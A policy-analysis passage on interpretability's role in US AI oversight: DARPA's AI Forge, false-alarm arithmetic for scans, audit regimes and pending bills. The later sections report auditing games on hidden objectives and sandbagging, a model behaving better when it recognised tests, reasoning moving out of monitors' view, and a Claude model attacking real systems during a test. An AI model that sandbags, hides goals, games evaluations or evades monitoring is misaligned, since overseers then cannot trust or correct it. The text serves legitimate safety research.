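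DARPA did not name the eight workshop companies when it launched the programme, and GovSignals' list of participants includes no companies. No public document appears to specify which company will provide which model, or whether any company will let a university team see a closed model's internals.

In October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to another federal project, the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*). That gift helps scientists use the companies' products. It is harder to ask a company to open a model's internals, because it could lose trade secrets, or outsiders could find a fault before it does. DARPA offers companies that join AI Forge credibility in national security work and help from university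 researchers. Those may be good reasons to donate credits, but they are weaker reasons to let academics examine the internals of an unreleased model.

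## Verification tool or long-term research

How hard the government should press companies to open up their models depends on what examiners could learn from the internals. People who want interpretability in federal policy disagree about this, and most hold one of three views.

Some people treat interpretability as a *verification tool*, a method whose result can justify approving, blocking or deploying a particular model because its users know how often it is wrong. If such a tool existed, Congress could reasonably require developers to scan every model before release, and an agency could block any that failed.

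Others treat interpretability as a research bet that the government funds without knowing whether or when the methods will work. This view justifies grants, computing and access to models, but not compulsory scans, because officials would not know what to do with the results.

A middle view treats interpretability as supporting evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. On this view, auditors should be able to examine a model's internals, and developers should report what their own examinations found, but no model would pass or fail on these findings alone.

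Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how such an argument works. Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment (goals that conflict with the developer's) on four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they support the stronger claim, provided they do not all share the same weakness.

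Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, the current assessment and the company's experience with earlier models could both be too favourable for the same reason. Even a mediocre examination of the models' internals would help, because it would tend to go wrong for different reasons.

### What a scan's error rates would mean

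Suppose a regulator scans 10,000 model versions, of which 100 have a dangerous flaw. The scan catches 90 per cent of the flawed versions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about 15 per cent of the alarms (90 of 585) are correct. If the regulator blocked every flagged version, it would block 90 flawed versions and 495 sound ones, and it would still approve ten flawed ones. Few developers would accept that result, and the public shouldn't either if the flaw were serious enough.

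The same scan would be very useful for deciding which versions to investigate. A team with time to examine 585 versions closely would find about six flawed ones if it chose at random, and 90 if it chose the ones the scan flagged.

The 15 per cent figure depends on how common the flaw is as well as on how accurate the scan is. If only ten of the 10,000 versions were flawed, the scan would give nine true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be right. Nobody knows how common hidden deception is among real models.

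The scan's error rates are also hard to measure. Researchers need models they already know are flawed to find out how many a scan misses, and they have few natural examples. If a scan catches nine out of ten flawed models, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Researchers can plant flaws to get more examples, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

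False alarms cause a similar difficulty, because when a scan flags a model and investigators find nothing wrong, either the scan was wrong or the investigators missed a problem.

### What DARPA wants from interpretability

The Action Plan's call for "breakthroughs" put interpretability among the research bets. AI Forge, the programme that followed from it, is harder to classify. In the June 2026 report that sets out the programme's challenges, DARPA says it wants "operational interpretability", which would help military and intelligence staff understand a model's reasoning, anticipate its failures and oversee it. The report lists five interpretability challenges:

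1. *Causal interpretability.* Researchers would identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision, so that operators can predict how the model will behave under stress.
2. *Failures that develop slowly.* They would trace a failure that appears only after many interactions back to its cause, without access to the model's internals.
3. *Automation.* Software would produce explanations for different users, with continuous checks that the explanations are true. DARPA worries about "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a model too much.
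4. *Agents.* Researchers would explain why a system that plans, uses tools and updates its memory took a particular series of actions.
5. *Scientific discovery.* They would find ways to check the work of AI systems that know more than human experts do.

This is a broad definition of interpretability. The work on slow failures rules out looking inside the model, and the work on scientific discovery is mostly about checking results. A university could therefore win an interpretability award without doing any mechanistic work.

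DARPA wants the causal work to produce something close to a verification tool, which operators would use to "accurately predict, explain, and audit model behavior". But in the same sentence it describes today's causal methods as "academic proofs-of-concept", so it is betting on research that might produce such a tool. In its request to universities, DARPA calls the projects "high-risk, high-reward". NSF presents it as a hypothesis that this research will speed up the adoption of AI.

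DARPA focuses on methods other than interpretability when it writes about certifying systems. It wants robustness benchmarks credible enough to support "high-stakes certification and deployment decisions". For AI control, it wants tests that predict how an agent will perform, as evidence for "a broader assurance case that includes interpretability, monitoring, and containment". Interpretability is therefore supporting evidence in an assurance case, which is much the same thing as a safety case.

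The division is clearer in the second cycle. GovSignals lists two interpretability challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". Justifying "continued trust in a system for a particular mission" falls under the new area of AI assurance. This separation is sensible because an interpretability team can find out why a drone's software misread a map without also having to decide whether the drone should fly.

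### Tests, audits and bills

Elsewhere in the government, officials who assess particular models start with what the models can do. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. Another NIST document argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. Interpretability researchers would have to do the same before officials could rely on a scan.

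Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gives test results direct consequences. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises it as an order on cyber defence that includes classified benchmarks for AI models. According to a memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, if the director of the National Security Agency decides that a model's cyber capabilities exceed a classified threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get the model. Developers take part voluntarily.

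Capability testing is the closest thing to a verification tool in current federal policy. It works because testers can directly observe what a model does. If a model breaks into a test computer, they know it is able to. They have no equally direct way to establish that a model is honest.

The memo recommends that federally funded research centres run the tests and report one of three results: the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined". Many interpretability findings would be "undetermined" for now. The memo estimates that this outside assessment would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year, at least twice a generous estimate of the annual cost of AI Forge's awards.

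The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, allows for more kinds of evidence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Interpretability could contribute to the monitoring and the audits.

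How much it contributes will depend on the auditors and their standards. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Even with access to a model's internals, an auditor without interpretability specialists could do little but accept the developer's reading of them.

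Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so officials would need evidence that could justify approving or rejecting it. They could use capability tests to assess the risk of cyberattacks, but would have to weigh several imperfect kinds of evidence to assess deception. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which might suit interpretability better because the evaluators could follow up a suspicious finding over weeks.

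Amodei has moved in the same direction. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for frontier AI in general. Interpretability is not one of the five, but Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". He had earlier proposed giving embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators. If that access includes a model's internal calculations, it would settle a point that Anthropic's June framework left open.

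### How well current tools find hidden flaws

The best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden flaw is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would please the automated graders used in training, even when users would not want it to, and to hide this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to find it.

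Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three succeeded. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, probing questions and data searches. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

This is good evidence that auditors need more than chat access to a model. It is weaker evidence that they need interpretability in particular, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals. The game also used only one model, which was flawed, so it did not test for false alarms.

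The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test that included models with nothing wrong with them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. Another team tried to identify the sandbagging models, using the models' answers, their internals or further training.

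The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Methods that relied on the models' answers failed. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, were more promising but also made mistakes. Further training worked best at recovering hidden ability, and a single correct example of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance. But the training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly accused some of them.

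Five models are too few to estimate error rates, but the result is a reason not to write interpretability into law as the sole method for finding hidden behaviour. The most effective technique in this test required permission to train the model further but no understanding of its internals. A law that gave auditors broad access would let them use whichever method worked.

Nanda, of Google DeepMind, had already argued against relying on interpretability to catch deception in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He pointed out that current methods capture only part of what happens inside a model, and capture it with errors, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception cannot tell whether the model is honest or the method missed something. He did not think testing a model from the outside would be reliable either, and recommended using both because each might catch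 the other's mistakes.

His argument is strongest against using a scan to clear a model. It is weaker against using one to raise suspicion, since a method that examines only part of a model can still reveal something alarming. A rule that let a bad scan trigger a closer investigation, but required developers to run other tests even after a good one, would fit what he wrote.

Nanda later said he had been influenced by Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour, during which the model sometimes remarked that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. They learned that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, though they had not proved it safe or unsafe. An auditor could use this kind of finding to decide how much weight to give the rest of a safety case.

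### Anthropic's tools in late 2026

Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This admission is credible because it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest in promoting the tools.

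The update also says the work has become more urgent because models are starting to do more of their thinking without writing it down. Developers have caught many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, evidence from a model's internals will matter more even if interpretability tools do not improve, because monitoring written reasoning, the main alternative, will become less effective.

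Lindsey's team also investigates incidents after they happen, including one in which a Claude model attacked real people and systems during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. False alarms are much less of a problem here because the investigators already know that something went wrong and do not have to pick a few flawed models out of thousands. They can also check a proposed cause by changing the model's internal activity and rerunning the same situation. DARPA asks universities for the same kind of work in its second-cycle challenge on "causal accountability". A government laboratory could probably use this work sooner than it could use a scan for approving models.

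Anthropic has at most about thirteen months left to reach its 2027 goal of reliably detecting most model problems. Lindsey writes that the team has shifted from trying to fully explain how models work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic might still reach the goal with these narrower tools, especially now that AI does much of the research. To demonstrate success, Anthropic would have to show how many problems the tools miss, including problems its own researchers did not plant.
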